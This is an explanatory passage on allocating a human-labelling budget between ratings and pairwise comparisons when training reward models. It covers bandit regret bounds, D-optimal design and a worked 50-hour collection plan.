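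Using ratings alone raised the final opportunity cost by a factor of 1.3 to 16. Comparisons alone did about as well as the full method when each comparison used as much of the budget as two ratings. When each used as much as three, the opportunity cost rose by 57–167% for comparisons alone and by 43–88% for the full method. The case for mixing therefore depends heavily on how much of the budget a comparison uses. It also depends on the assumed accuracies, which imply that a rating is about twice as noisy as one impression in a comparison. This ratio is larger than any Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found in their datasets, and it favours comparisons.

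A much simpler rule, which spends half the budget on ratings and half on comparisons and lets the method choose only what to judge, came fairly close. It was worse in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%, and the difference in the other two could be chance. Working in batches does little harm if the batches are small. The opportunity cost rose by 5% to 8% with 32 batches, but by 31% to 145% with four.

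Assuming the wrong noise levels can do more harm. When the simulated evaluators were more accurate than the method assumed, the opportunity cost was 41% higher with 80 items and 74% higher with 160 than with the right values. The method used too low a probability that a good item would get several thumbs-up in a row. It therefore gave too much weight to the first items that did, started comparing them early and collected too few ratings of the others. There was no measurable harm when the evaluators were less accurate than assumed.

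Goldberger and Rudi did not test human evaluators. A convincing experiment would pay groups of annotators for the same number of hours, with one group giving both ratings and comparisons and each of the others giving only one type. It would then check the selected responses against a large, separate set of votes.

### If the formats share only an order

All of this relies on a common utility, which lets a rating of A change the prediction for a comparison of A with B. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, assume much less. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality and incurs a penalty, called regret, whenever it picks an inferior one. Here it picks one option to rate and one pair to compare in every round. The two formats are linked only by the assumption that, in any pair, the option with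 the higher average rating wins more than half of the comparisons, so the size of a rating difference doesn't predict the size of the majority.

An analyst then can't combine ratings and comparisons into one estimate, but can still combine the conclusions drawn from each. The simpler of their two algorithms keeps a single list of candidates and drops an option as soon as either its ratings or its comparisons show that it is inferior.

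Wang and colleagues also prove how much regret any reasonable learner must accept. To rule out an inferior option $k$, the learner needs a certain total of evidence, and evidence from ratings and comparisons counts towards the same total. The cheapest way to reach it is to use only one format for each option. Up to constants, and if the best opponent for $k$ is the best option, the regret from $k$ over $T$ rounds is at least

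$$\min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{\Delta_k^R},\ \frac{1-\alpha}{\Delta_k^D}\right\}\log T$$

Here $\Delta_k^R$ is the best option's average rating minus that of $k$, $\Delta_k^D$ is the best option's share of votes against $k$ minus one half, and $\alpha$ is the weight on regret from ratings. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and an option has an approval rate 0.1 below the best and loses to the best 80% of the time. Its terms are 5 for ratings and 1.7 for comparisons, so the learner should use comparisons to identify it as worse. If the two gaps were reversed, ratings would have the smaller term. The more elaborate algorithm reaches this bound up to a constant by learning which format suits each option.

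This is a fallback for projects that fail the test of a shared utility but can still assume that both formats rank the options in the same order. An answer about one option doesn't improve the estimate for another, and the method finds a winner but no preference vector. Regret is also the wrong measure for most labelling projects, which pay the same to judge a bad response as a good one. It suits a live service better, where every poor option goes to a real user.

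### Choosing judgements to learn the weights

A reward model has to score responses that nobody has labelled, so its developer cares about $w$ more than about the best few items in a pool. Statisticians call the choice of measurements for this purpose optimal design. The most common criterion, D-optimality, maximises the determinant of the information matrix $H$, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. Adding a judgement with row $z$ and information $I$ changes the logarithm of the determinant by

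$$\log\!\big(1 + I\,z^\top H^{-1} z\big)$$

so a good judgement has an unpredictable answer (a high $I$) and a linear predictor that the data so far leave uncertain (a high $z^\top H^{-1}z$). Ratings and comparisons compete on equal terms once we divide by their costs.

The features in the presidential example were correct facts and length in tens of words. Let their weights have variances of 0.04 and 0.01, respectively. A comparison of two equally long answers, one right and one wrong, has the row $(1, 0)$ and a predictor variance of 0.04. A comparison of two correct answers that differ by 40 words has the row $(0, 4)$ and a predictor variance of 0.16. If both votes are about equally hard to predict, the developer learns more from the pair that differs in length.

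The neutral level causes the same problem here as the average utility did earlier. A rating of the correct 33-word answer has the row $(1, 3.3, -1)$. If the neutral level has a variance of 0.5, the predictor has a variance of 0.65, and D-optimality favours the rating. But more than three quarters of that variance comes from the neutral level, which is useless for ranking answers to the same prompt. A developer who only needs rankings should apply the criterion to $w$ alone, or choose the judgements that most reduce the average variance of the gaps between responses like those the model will score.

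*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee et al., 2024) extends the theory to lists of candidate answers. Its design sets the probability that annotators see each list. It analyses absolute scores and rankings separately, so how to divide a budget between them remains unresolved. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies Fisher information to the last layer of a neural reward model to find comparisons that are hard to predict and cover new parts of the feature space. The features change during training, so a design that is optimal now may not be optimal later, which is another reason to label in batches.

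### Running a collection round

1. Decide what the labels are for. Choosing the best response, learning $w$ and setting a release threshold can lead to different allocations.
2. Take the noise levels and the times per answer from the pilot study.
3. Set aside about a tenth of the budget for randomly chosen comparisons. A method that seeks out close pairs leaves few pairs of clearly different quality, and those are the ones that identify the gain of the rating scale and reveal a bad link function.
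4. Calculate the information per minute for each format, both for random pairs and for close ones. If ratings win for random pairs and comparisons win for close ones, start with ratings. If one format wins for both, use it throughout, apart from any overlap set the model needs.
5. Fit the model and choose the next batch one judgement at a time. After each choice, update $H$ as if the answer had already arrived, so that the batch doesn't ask for the same information twenty times.
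6. Refit after every batch, and stop when another one would hardly change the decisions.

For a worked allocation, take 50 prompts with eight responses each, where the project wants the best response to each prompt. Utilities within a prompt have a standard deviation of 1. A rating has a noise of 1.0, including differences between raters, and takes 50 seconds. A comparison has a noise of 0.8 in the gap and takes 90 seconds. Both noise levels come from the earlier example of annotator offsets and shared errors. An hour buys 72 ratings or 40 comparisons, and leaves the gap between two responses with this variance:

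| An hour spent on | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All eight responses to a prompt, evenly | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Two nearly equal responses | 0.056 | 0.025 |

Ratings are better for the first pass, because many random pairs are too lopsided to be worth a vote. Comparisons are better for separating the leaders. With 50 hours, the project could divide the time like this:

| Purpose | Judgements | Minutes |
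|---|---|---|
| Check on the model | 200 comparisons of random pairs | 300 |
| First pass | 800 ratings, two per response | 667 |
| Separating the leaders | 1,355 comparisons among the top three for each prompt | 2,033 |

The last row allows nine votes on each of the three pairs per prompt. If the three leaders are nearly equal, the typical error in the gap between two of them is 0.26. Spending the same 2,033 minutes on more ratings of these leaders would give an error of 0.33. The project should start with three votes per pair and save the rest for prompts that are still undecided.

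Keeping three responses per prompt is a guess. After two ratings each, the estimated gap between two responses has a typical error of 1.0, so the best response to some prompts will be dropped. Simulating the whole round with the measured noise levels would show whether keeping four is worth the extra comparisons.

The advantage of comparisons in the last stage is also easily lost. If the analyst can estimate the raters' offsets well enough to reduce the rating noise to 0.8, both formats reach an error of 0.26. The advantage also disappears at the original noise levels if a comparison takes 150 seconds instead of 90.
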